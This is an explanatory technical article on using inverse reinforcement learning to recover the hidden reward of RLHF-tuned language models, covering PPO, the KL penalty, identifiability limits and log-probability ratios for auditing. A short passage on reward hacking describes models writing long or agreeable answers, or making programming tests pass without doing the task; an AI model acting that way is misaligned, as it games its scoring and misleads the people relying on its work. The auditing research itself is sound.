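# Reconstructing the reward functions of RLHF-trained language models with inverse reinforcement learning

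## The hidden reward and the attempt to recover it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model so that its outputs score highly on a *reward*, a number that stands for human preferences. Developers use it to help turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. People outside the company can see what the tuned model writes, but they rarely see the reward used to tune it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) techniques infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent pursues that reward. Since late 2023, a few research groups have applied IRL and related techniques to tuned language models to try to recover their rewards.

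Nearly all of this research compares two versions of one model. The *base model* is the model before reward-based tuning, although its developers have often already fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. The *tuned model* is the same model after reward-based tuning. The *true reward* is the one the experimenters used in tuning, and the *recovered reward* is the function the recovery method returns.

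### How RLHF works

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one, so the same prompt can produce many different responses. Nobody has a formula for which response is better, and asking people to grade every response during training would be far too slow. RLHF therefore trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict human judgements. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), developers usually fine-tune the language model on instructions first, then train the reward model on human comparisons of its responses, and finally tune the language model to score well on the reward model.

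The comparisons are simple to collect. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people a prompt with four responses and asked them to pick the best, so that the effort of reading the prompt went further. Other developers use pairs. The reward model $r(x, y)$ takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number, and its training rests on the *Bradley–Terry model* of choice:

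$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal reward, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one response's reward is one unit higher, its chance rises to 73%, and at three units higher it rises to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula.

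In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is designed to avoid overly large updates. PPO computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further out no longer increases the objective.

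PPO restrains each single update, but many small updates can still carry a model a long way. This is a problem because a reward model is only an approximation, and a language model under enough pressure will find text that scores well and reads badly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, therefore charged the tuned model for every departure from the base model. With this *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, the tuned model maximises

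$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[ R^*(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} \right]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi$ the tuned model, $\pi_0$ the base model and $R^*$ the true reward. The logarithm is the *log-probability ratio* of the response, and its average over the tuned model's responses is the KL divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Ziegler and colleagues either fixed it or adjusted it during training to hold the divergence at a chosen level.

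In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, for example, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tuned small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. To calculate the reward, they added up the sentiment ratings of the words in a text, each between −4 and +4, divided the sum by five, and capped the result at 10 in either direction. One word with the top rating thus added 0.8 to the reward. They set $\beta$ to 0.5. If the tuned model is four times as likely as the base model to write a particular review, the penalty on that review is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, which cancels most of the 0.8 from one top-rated word.

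The tuned model is thus a compromise between the reward and the habits of the base model, so its outputs are evidence about the reward mainly when compared with the base model's. If the optimisation were perfect, an exact formula would link the reward to the two models' probabilities, which is one reason recovery looks feasible. Real training departs from this ideal. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, mixed ordinary text prediction into the tuning of some models to restore performance lost on public benchmarks. To an outsider, the resulting changes would look like effects of the reward.

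### Why anyone would want the reward back

The most obvious reason to recover a model's reward function is that its developer may keep it secret. An auditor or regulator who wants to know what the developer tuned the model to do may have access only to the model. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presents reward recovery as a toolkit for auditors, safety teams and regulators.

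Even the developer may not know what its reward model favours, because the reward model is itself a large neural network. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model can learn to score well by writing long answers instead of factual ones, agreeing with the user instead of helping, or making a programming test pass without doing the task. This is called *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without the quality that the score was supposed to measure. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), treats some over-optimisation as inevitable when the target is a learned reward model. It also covers the shift from human to AI feedback, where there may be no person who made the individual judgements and could explain them.

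A reward can also encourage unintended behavior alongside the intended behavior. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) studied safety tuning with a publicly available reward model and found that the training also made the language model more permissive in discussing illegal acts. A developer with access to the reward model can look for such problems by using it to score test sentences. The case for inferring the reward from the tuned model is strongest when the reward is unavailable, or when the question is how the reward affected the model.

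### Intention, training reward and learned goals

That last possibility calls for some care with words, since "objective" can mean any of three things in this literature:

- *The developers' intention* is what they hoped to get, for example an assistant that gives accurate answers.
- *The training reward* is the function that actually produced the scores. If the people comparing answers tended to favour long ones, it pays for length as well as accuracy.
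- *The tuned model's goals* are whatever now steers its outputs. The term is loose, and it need not imply anything like a human purpose. The model may have picked up a taste for length only on the kinds of question it met in training, or a cruder rule such as adding more bullet points.

The intended goal, the training reward and the goals a model learns can all differ from one another. Marks and colleagues illustrate a gap between the last two with the word "precious", which might be rated positive in the feedback data but represented as negative in the tuned model's internal state. In that case the training reward was sound and the model learned it badly. With length bias, the model may have learned its reward very well, and the fault is in the reward itself.

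Several of the papers switch between these meanings. Beigi and colleagues want to find the objective that a model "has actually internalized", but one of their main measures of success is correlation with the reward used in training. If a model had learned something other than its training reward, a method that correctly reported this would score lower on that measure.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

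IRL is much older than RLHF-trained language models. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They intended it for teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and for finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) developed the first use in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is driving on a motorway, where a good driver balances speed, following distance, lane choice and other considerations. Most people can do this, but few could state the exact weight they give each one. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ describes the situation (whether the car has just hit another, whether it is in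 the middle lane) and $w$ holds the unknown weights. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary way of driving. It finds the weights under which the expert outscores every way of driving tried so far by the widest margin, trains a new driver on those weights, and repeats until the margin is close to zero.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a way of driving, or a mixture of several, that produces each feature about as often as the expert does. The result scores about as well as the expert under any weights on those features, including the true ones, so the method works without identifying the true weights. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that they may never recover the expert's reward function. This hardly matters to someone building a self-driving car, but an auditor wants the weights themselves, and the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find them.

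IRL is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. IRL methods therefore need a further principle for choosing among possible rewards, and the work on language models draws on three families of these methods.

*Max-margin* methods look for a reward under which the observed behaviour scores clearly higher than the alternatives. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models with the loss $\max(0, M - \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward of the tuned model's output minus that of the base model's output, and $M$ is the required margin. Max-margin methods have trouble with imperfect behaviour, because there may be no reward that makes it clearly better than everything else.

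*Maximum-entropy* methods, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced, treat behaviour as random, with the probability of an option growing exponentially with its reward, so options with equal reward are equally probable. They then select the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable. An occasional bad choice counts against a candidate reward without ruling it out, which suits language models because they choose their outputs at random.

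Bayesian methods infer a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to obtain this distribution. Bou and colleagues use pairs of model outputs as the evidence instead, and treat a wide distribution as a sign that many different reward functions remain compatible with the data.

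Text generation fits this framework well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The action only adds to the text, so its result is certain, unlike the result of an action in driving. Bou et al. and Patel et al. simplify further by treating a whole response as one action, which removes planning over time. Sun and van der Schaar focus mainly on a different application, learning a reward model from human experts for future training. In reward recovery, the expert is the tuned model.

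### The standard test of a recovery method

Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model can check whether a reward recovered from it is right, so researchers test recovery methods on models whose reward they know. They choose a true reward, tune a base model on it with PPO, withhold the reward from the recovery method, and compare the method's result with the original. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) established this approach, using small models and a reward for avoiding toxic language.

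One way to evaluate a recovered reward is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of output pairs in which it scores the tuned model's output above the base model's. This is easy to compute and doesn't require knowing the true reward, but it can overstate how well a method works. If the tuned model's outputs often share an incidental feature, such as an opening phrase, a recovered reward that only detects that phrase will have high accuracy. The correlation between the recovered and true rewards over a varied set of texts is a more direct check.

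A *retraining test* takes more compute. The experimenters tune the base model on the recovered reward and compare the result with tuning on the true reward. Bou and colleagues check whether the average reward rises along a similar curve, whether the KL divergence stays under control, and whether toxic outputs become rarer at a similar rate. Success shows that the recovered reward is good enough to train with, which is similar to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, but two rather different rewards could both pass.

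In their main experiments, Joselowitz and colleagues and Bou and colleagues both use the negated score of a toxicity classifier as the hidden reward. This reward covers only one theme, whereas a commercial assistant's reward may have to balance helpfulness, tone, safety and accuracy. Success in recovering the simpler reward is therefore only weak evidence that the more complex one could be recovered.

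### What a method needs to see

Recovery methods also differ in how much of the model, and of its training, they require.

| Access | What the method uses | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Responses sampled from both models to the same prompts | Beigi and colleagues |
| Outputs and base-model features | The same kind of response pairs, which the base model or another fixed encoder converts into lists of numbers | Joselowitz and colleagues; Patel and colleagues; Bou and colleagues |
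| Output probabilities | The probability that each model gives to a text | Methods based on the log-probability ratio |
| Activations | The tuned model's internal state as it reads contrasting texts | Marks and colleagues |
| Checkpoints and reward scores | Copies of the model saved during tuning, with the scores of their responses | Chen and colleagues |

Some of these requirements are less demanding than they sound. The base-model features only represent text as numbers, and extracting them does not require access to the tuned model's internals. Patel and colleagues' method can use toxicity labels but also runs without them. Marks and colleagues need the base model only to find the five layers that tuning changed most.

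Other requirements rule out most outsiders. Chen and colleagues work from the reward scores themselves, so they recover a readable description of a reward whose values they already have. This is a task for a developer, or for an auditor with the developer's cooperation. Probabilities and activations are available to anyone when a company publishes the weights of the model from both before and after tuning. Sampling outputs requires the least access, but it still requires both versions, and people who can query a commercial assistant usually can't query the version from before tuning.

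## What a tuned model's outputs determine about its reward

If tuning were perfect, someone with the base and tuned models could calculate much of the true reward from their probabilities. The formula for this calculation also shows which parts of the reward no method could recover, however much data it had.

### The formula for a perfectly tuned model

For a prompt $x$, let $J_x(\pi)$ be the KL-penalised objective, which is the average reward of a model $\pi$'s responses minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the base model.

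The best possible model multiplies the base model's probability for each response by an exponential function of the response's reward, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{R^*(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{R^*(x,y)/\beta}$$

To check this, solve the formula for $R^*$ and substitute the result into the objective. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

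$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) built a widely used training method on this formula, which it credits to earlier work. The formula holds for any reward function. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) points out that the formula follows from the objective, so the ideal result is the same whether PPO or another algorithm does the optimising.

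Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and $\beta$ is 1:

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | Tuned probability | Log-probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 2.79$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the tuned probabilities. Response B became slightly less likely even though its reward is positive, because C gained more. A fall in probability therefore doesn't show that a response's reward was negative.

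### Calculating the reward from probabilities

Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$R^*(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, the log-probability ratios rise by exactly 1 from A to B and again from B to C, just as the rewards do. Adding $\log Z$, which is 1.03, gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Calculating $Z$ requires the rewards, though, so someone who has only the two models' probabilities can work out the differences between the rewards but not their absolute values.

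Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues use the relationship to train models without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model until $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio predicts which responses people preferred. In reward recovery, the tuned model already exists and the log-probability ratio can serve as the recovered reward, although this has had mixed results on real models.

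### Calculating the reward from outputs alone

Many outsiders can sample responses but can't see their probabilities. In principle, samples are enough. Take one response from each model to the same prompt, shuffle them, and ask which one the tuned model wrote. If the two texts are $y$ and $y'$, either the tuned model wrote $y$ and the base model wrote $y'$, or the reverse. Before anyone reads the texts the two cases are equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives

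$$P(\text{tuned model wrote } y) = \frac{\pi(y|x)\,\pi_0(y'|x)}{\pi(y|x)\,\pi_0(y'|x) + \pi_0(y|x)\,\pi(y'|x)} = \sigma\big(\ell(y) - \ell(y')\big)$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the log-probability ratio $\log \pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)$. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, with the log-probability ratio in place of the reward. An appendix to *RLVF* (2024) derives the same result for artificial preference data in which one model always supplies the preferred response and another the rejected one.

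A researcher can therefore label each tuned model output "preferred" and each base model output "rejected", then train an ordinary reward model on the pairs. With unlimited pairs and a flexible enough reward model, the best fit is the log-probability ratio plus a constant for each prompt. If the tuning was perfect, this equals the true reward divided by $\beta$, again plus a constant for each prompt. In the example, when a pair contains A and C, the chance that the tuned model wrote C is $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, from which the reward model can recover the reward gap of 2 between them.

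A max-margin fit lacks this guarantee. Suppose there are only two possible responses, their rewards differ by 0.2, and $\beta$ is 1. The better response then comes from the tuned model in 55% of the pairs that contain both. If the rewards differ by 3, the figure is 95%. A Bradley–Terry fit recovers both gaps, but the max-margin loss is lowest in both cases when the fitted gap equals the chosen margin $M$. The max-margin fit therefore shows which response has the higher reward but not by how much. With more responses, the scores must also be consistent across pairs, which changes the fitted gaps but does not generally make them correct.

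The derivation also limits pairwise accuracy. In the three-response example, the true reward scores the tuned model's output above the base model's in 57% of pairs, and no other reward could do better. The two models give the same response in another 28%, and the base model gives the better one in the remaining 15%. In a real experiment, a recovered reward that is clearly more accurate than the true one either overfits its pairs or reflects a change in the outputs that the true reward doesn't explain.

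The condition of unlimited data is hard to meet for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so nearly every long response in a sample appears only once, and nobody can estimate its probability by counting how often it occurs. A recovery method therefore has to generalise from features of the text, and its result depends partly on which features it uses.

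### What stays undetermined

Outputs and probabilities depend on the reward only through its ratio to $\beta$, so they don't determine its scale. If the three rewards were 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and $\beta$ were 0.1, the tuned model would not change. An auditor who doesn't know $\beta$ can learn that the reward difference between A and B equals the difference between B and C, but can't tell a strong reward with a strong penalty from a weak reward with a weak penalty.

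A tuned model's outputs also don't determine the *constant for each prompt* in its reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal model if their difference depends only on the prompt. Subtracting five points from every answer to a medical question, for example, would not change the optimal model. An auditor can therefore compare the rewards for two answers to the same medical question, but not the rewards for a medical answer and a cooking answer. If researchers test a recovered reward by correlating it with the true one across many prompts, differences in the constants can lower the correlation even when the recovered reward ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly.

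Human comparisons don't determine this constant either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues show that rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices under the Bradley–Terry model. When people only compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model's overall level for each prompt comes from how the network generalises or from a later normalisation step, not from human judgement.

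The *division of the reward among tokens* is a further unknown. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually add the reward model's score at the end of the response, while they spread the KL penalty over all of its tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the log-probability ratio of a single token then measures in a perfectly tuned model:

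$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the response before that token, and $V_t$ is the value at that point, roughly the expected reward from there on after subtracting the KL penalty. When the rewards are summed over a response, all the values cancel except the first, which is the prompt constant $\beta \log Z(x)$. The outputs therefore determine the total reward up to that constant, but not how it is divided among the tokens. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved a more general result, that adding the change in some function of the state to the reward at each step, known as *potential shaping*, never changes which behaviour is optimal.

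Token-level log-probability ratios between the tuned and base models show where a high-scoring response became more likely, which may not be where the words that earned the score appear. Suppose the base model is equally likely to begin with "Sure" or "Sorry", and the opening word determines the rest of the response. The reward model gives a complete "Sure" response 1 point and a complete "Sorry" response 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The tuned model then begins with "Sure" 73% of the time. The log-probability ratio of "Sure" is 0.38, and the ratio of every later token is zero. The whole change in probability falls on the first token, even though the reward is given only after the last.

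Finally, outputs give no direct evidence about the reward for texts that neither model writes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that behaviour sampled from an agent doesn't constrain the reward in situations the agent can't reach. A language model usually gives every text a nonzero probability, so hardly any text is strictly unreachable, but a response that turns up once in a billion samples is effectively unreachable. An auditor may particularly want to know the reward for such a response if it is dangerous.

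An auditor with access to probabilities can calculate a ratio for any text, but that only partly solves this problem. PPO trains the model on responses it writes itself. If a response never came up during training, its probability changed only as a side effect of training on others, and its ratio may have little to do with its reward. The base model must also give some probability to every response the tuned model could produce, which is an assumption of the theorem behind the formula as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it.

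### How this fits the general theory

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* why such gaps are unavoidable for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. RLHF is close to this setting because its KL penalty can be treated, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues do, as a randomness bonus plus an extra reward for tokens that are likely under the base model.

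Cao and colleagues assumed that the observer knows the agent's *policy*, meaning the probability of every action in every situation. They proved that, whatever value is chosen for each situation, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the policy. Counting the unknowns shows why. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions in each, the reward function contains $n \times k$ unknown numbers. The probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so the policy contains only $n \times (k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ free. If a whole response counts as one action, the situations are prompts, and the free numbers are the prompt constants. If each token counts as an action, every partial text is a situation with its own free number, which is the freedom that potential shaping describes.

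Cao and colleagues also found ways to remove most of the ambiguity, but these don't work well for text. An observer can recover the reward up to a single constant by watching two agents that share it but discount future reward differently, or that act in environments with sufficiently different rules. Language models all act under the same rule, that each new token extends the text, and RLHF typically doesn't discount future reward. A second model tuned on the same reward from another base model wouldn't supply the missing information either, because its log-probability ratios also have an unknown constant for each prompt.

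Another result is that, in tasks that last a fixed number of steps, the reward can be recovered up to a single constant only if the agent can reach every situation after the same number of steps. Text generation does not meet this condition, because a partial response of three tokens can occur only after three steps, and a model answering one prompt cannot reach another prompt.

Skalse and colleagues found that an agent that always takes the best action reveals much less about its reward than one that chooses randomly but favours better actions. Without a KL penalty, a perfectly optimised model would always write response C, and an observer would learn only that C has the highest reward. The penalty keeps some probability on all three responses, and those probabilities carry information about the reward gaps. Noisy human comparisons are informative for the same reason. If people always chose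 the better response, their choices would show only the order of the rewards, but the frequency of their mistakes shows how close two rewards are.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitating an agent from understanding its preferences. Someone who only wants to train another model from the same base can ignore the prompt constants, which don't affect the result, and correct the scale by adjusting $\beta$. Quite different rewards can therefore pass a retraining test. Some methods try to represent this uncertainty by returning a range of rewards.

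### If the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong

Everything so far assumes that tuning reached the optimum. The formula is a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how an agent's reward determines what it does, and real training satisfies it only approximately. Ideally, a small error in this assumption would cause only a small error in the recovered reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the assumed model of an agent's behaviour are harmless, meaning that the recovered reward is still guaranteed to rank all policies correctly. For agents that maximise reward plus a randomness bonus, the only harmless error is using the wrong weight for the bonus. In RLHF, this corresponds to using the wrong $\beta$, which changes only the reward's scale. A method that assumes the agent always acts optimally can't guarantee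 a correct ranking even when that assumption is true.

That study treated any change in the ranking, however small, as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured the size of the error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They proved that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can be compatible with an error close to 1. This holds for any behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including the usual models of random choice.

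In the three-response example, replacing the rewards with 0, 0.01 and 0.02 changes the tuned probabilities to 49.6%, 30.1% and 20.3%. Reversing the signs of these rewards gives 50.3%, 29.9% and 19.7%. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but no probability differs by more than one percentage point. A slight flaw in training or a small sample could easily make one look like the other.

This is a worst case, and it arises here because the reward barely changed the model. When a reward changes probabilities a lot, as a strong penalty on toxic language might, a small disturbance is unlikely to reverse the apparent preference. The theorem is more worrying for weaker parts of the same reward, such as a slight preference for flattering answers. Skalse and Abate also found that even tiny mistakes about how much someone discounts later rewards, or how their actions affect the world, can cause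 large errors. These findings apply less to language models than to people, because the effect of each token is known exactly.

Some experimental evidence supports a milder view. Skalse and Abate cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that an incorrect behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the behavioural model becomes more accurate. This suggests that even incomplete information about how the developer trained a language model is useful for recovering its reward.

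### Why simplicity cannot separate the reward from imperfect optimisation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't infer both the reward and the flaws in the optimisation from the same behaviour by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward can explain it given a suitable planner.

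Preferring simple explanations doesn't remove the problem, because several absurd explanations are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann give three:

- The agent has a reward of zero for everything, and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The agent receives a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
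- The agent receives a reward of −1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each explanation is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases is much longer, so an observer who favours simple explanations tends to reject it. The realistic account also has an opposite, about as simple, in which every preference is reversed and the person plans to minimise reward. The argument is partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and a contrived language could make the true explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that can't be derived from the behaviour alone.

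An auditor inferring a language model's reward is better placed than an observer inferring a person's, because RLHF is a known type of procedure. Developers use PPO to raise the reward, so the auditor can rule out that the model has been minimising it. But the auditor usually doesn't know how well the optimisation went. Suppose a tuned model almost never admits that it is unsure. The reward may have given no credit for admitting uncertainty, or it may have given a lot, but the base model did this so rarely that PPO had hardly any examples to reinforce. Both explanations could fit the same outputs, and neither is clearly simpler.

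### Where real training departs from the formula

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO as one approximate way to optimise the KL-penalised objective. Developers also stop training after a limited number of steps. The log-probability ratios generally move towards their final values at different rates, so stopping early can distort more than the scale of the reconstructed reward. If they all moved at the same rate, stopping early would look like using a larger $\beta$, and only the scale would be wrong.

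In the three-response example, a basic reinforcement learning method could adjust a separate score for each response, with the scores determining the probabilities. Its first step changes each score in proportion to the response's probability times its reward minus the average reward. The base model's average reward is 0.7, so the changes are in the proportions −0.35 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.26 for C. If training stopped there, the log-probability ratio would be 0.44 units higher for B than for A, but only 0.17 units higher for C than for B. An observer would conclude that the reward gap between A and B was more than twice the gap between B and C. Both gaps are actually 1, but the method learned faster about A because the base model wrote A more often.

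With enough training, the ratios in this small example would settle at their correct values. PPO differs in detail, but it also learns only from the responses it samples. Real language models have the further complication that they can't adjust each response separately, because all their responses depend on the same weights. Making one response more likely therefore changes the probabilities of many others.

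Several stages of training create a different problem. Suppose a developer tunes a base model on one reward, $R_1$, with penalty strength $\beta_1$, and then tunes the result on a second reward, $R_2$, with strength $\beta_2$. If the second stage measures its penalty from the model that the first stage produced, and both stages are perfect, comparing the final model with the original gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} = \frac{R_1(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{R_2(x,y)}{\beta_2} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

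When a model is tuned in two stages with different rewards, comparing the original model with the final one recovers a blend of the two rewards, which an auditor can't separate using only those two models. An auditor who also has a copy from between the stages can compare the models before and after each stage. Without that copy, a preference from an early safety stage may look like part of the final reward.

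The same thing happens if the first stage used ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Tan and Hong treat fine-tuning and RLHF as a single stage, reasoning that fine-tuning also pushes a model towards preferred outputs and so resembles training on a reward implied by the examples. This simplification is reasonable for studying how the finished model behaves, but for an auditor trying to discover what the developer's reward model favoured, it mixes that reward with the style of the example answers.

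Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every language model is optimal for some token-level reward. If someone fine-tuned a model on Shakespeare's plays without using a reward, the log-probability ratio between the tuned and original models would still define one, with high values for text that sounds like Shakespeare. A recovered reward that explains the tuned model perfectly is therefore not evidence that training used that reward.

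## Using probability ratios between tuned and base models as a reward

Anyone who can run both the tuned model and its base model can use the log-probability ratio between them as the recovered reward, without training anything. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the idea with DPO in 2023. They proved that the ratio can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt. Training leaves real models short of the optimum, so whether the ratio gives accurate rewards for them has to be tested empirically.

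### Calculating the ratio

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose some prompts and collect several responses to each. The responses can come from either model or from people.
2. Run each prompt and response through the tuned model, and record the log of the probability it gives to each token of the response. Do the same with the base model.
3. Subtract the base model's figure from the tuned model's for each token, and add up the differences.
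4. Multiply the total by $\beta$, if it is known.
5. Subtract the average score of all the responses to the same prompt.

The first four steps amount to this formula, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives it:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \Big[ \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

The fifth step removes the unknown constant for each prompt by subtracting the average over that prompt's responses. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) does this to both the rewards and the ratios before comparing them. In the earlier three-response example, the ratios of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 become −1, 0 and 1, and so do the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

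Length complicates the third step. A long response has a much lower probability than a short one, because each token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Most of this effect cancels in the ratio, since it lowers both models' probabilities, but small errors can still add up. Suppose imperfect tuning raised the log probability of each token of ordinary prose by 0.01, for reasons unrelated to the reward. The log ratio would then rise by 1 for a 100-token response and by 4 for a 400-token response, so the recovered reward would appear to favour length.

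Dividing by the number of tokens would remove this drift, but the score would no longer match the reward, because the formula relates the reward to the sum. In the earlier "Sure" and "Sorry" example, every response that begins with "Sure" has the same reward and the same total ratio of 0.38. Dividing by length would give a 10-token response a score of 0.038 and a 100-token response a score of 0.0038. It is safer to keep the sum and compare responses of similar length.

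### Choosing the base model

The formula needs the exact model the developer used as the reference for the KL penalty. This is usually a fine-tuned model, which companies don't always release. The original pretrained model is a poor substitute because the recovered reward would then include the effects of fine-tuning. When Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues wanted to apply DPO to existing preference data but didn't have the model that had produced it, they trained a substitute on the preferred responses. An auditor could try something similar with example answers, but any difference between the substitute and the developer's reference model would look like part of the reward.

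The tuned model's probabilities work badly as a reward without the base model's. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested how often released models gave a higher probability to the response people preferred in a pair. Most models did so less than 60% of the time on common datasets. On one of these datasets, Llama 2 7B Chat did so for 40% of pairs, or 53% after correcting for length. The researchers calculated that perfect tuning on the same preferences would have produced about 99% and 97%, respectively.

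Part of that gap may arise because developers used different preference data. But Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the base model's ranking of two responses, even when it moves their probabilities in the right direction. A tuned model's raw probabilities therefore mostly reflect which text was already likely under the base model. Subtracting the base model's log-probabilities from the tuned model's leaves only the change made by tuning.

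### Accuracy in models tuned with DPO

The ratio should work well as a reward for models tuned with DPO, because DPO trains it directly to predict people's choices. Researchers have compared this *implicit reward* with an ordinary, or *explicit*, reward model trained on the same preference data. They measure accuracy as the share of response pairs in which the reward scores the preferred response higher. The pairwise accuracy used in reward recovery instead compares the tuned model's outputs with the base model's.

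In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The two kinds were about equal on the held-out pairs, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments, but the explicit model was ahead in over 90% on the other datasets. The differences were modest, with the implicit reward's accuracy dropping by 3% on average and 7% at most.

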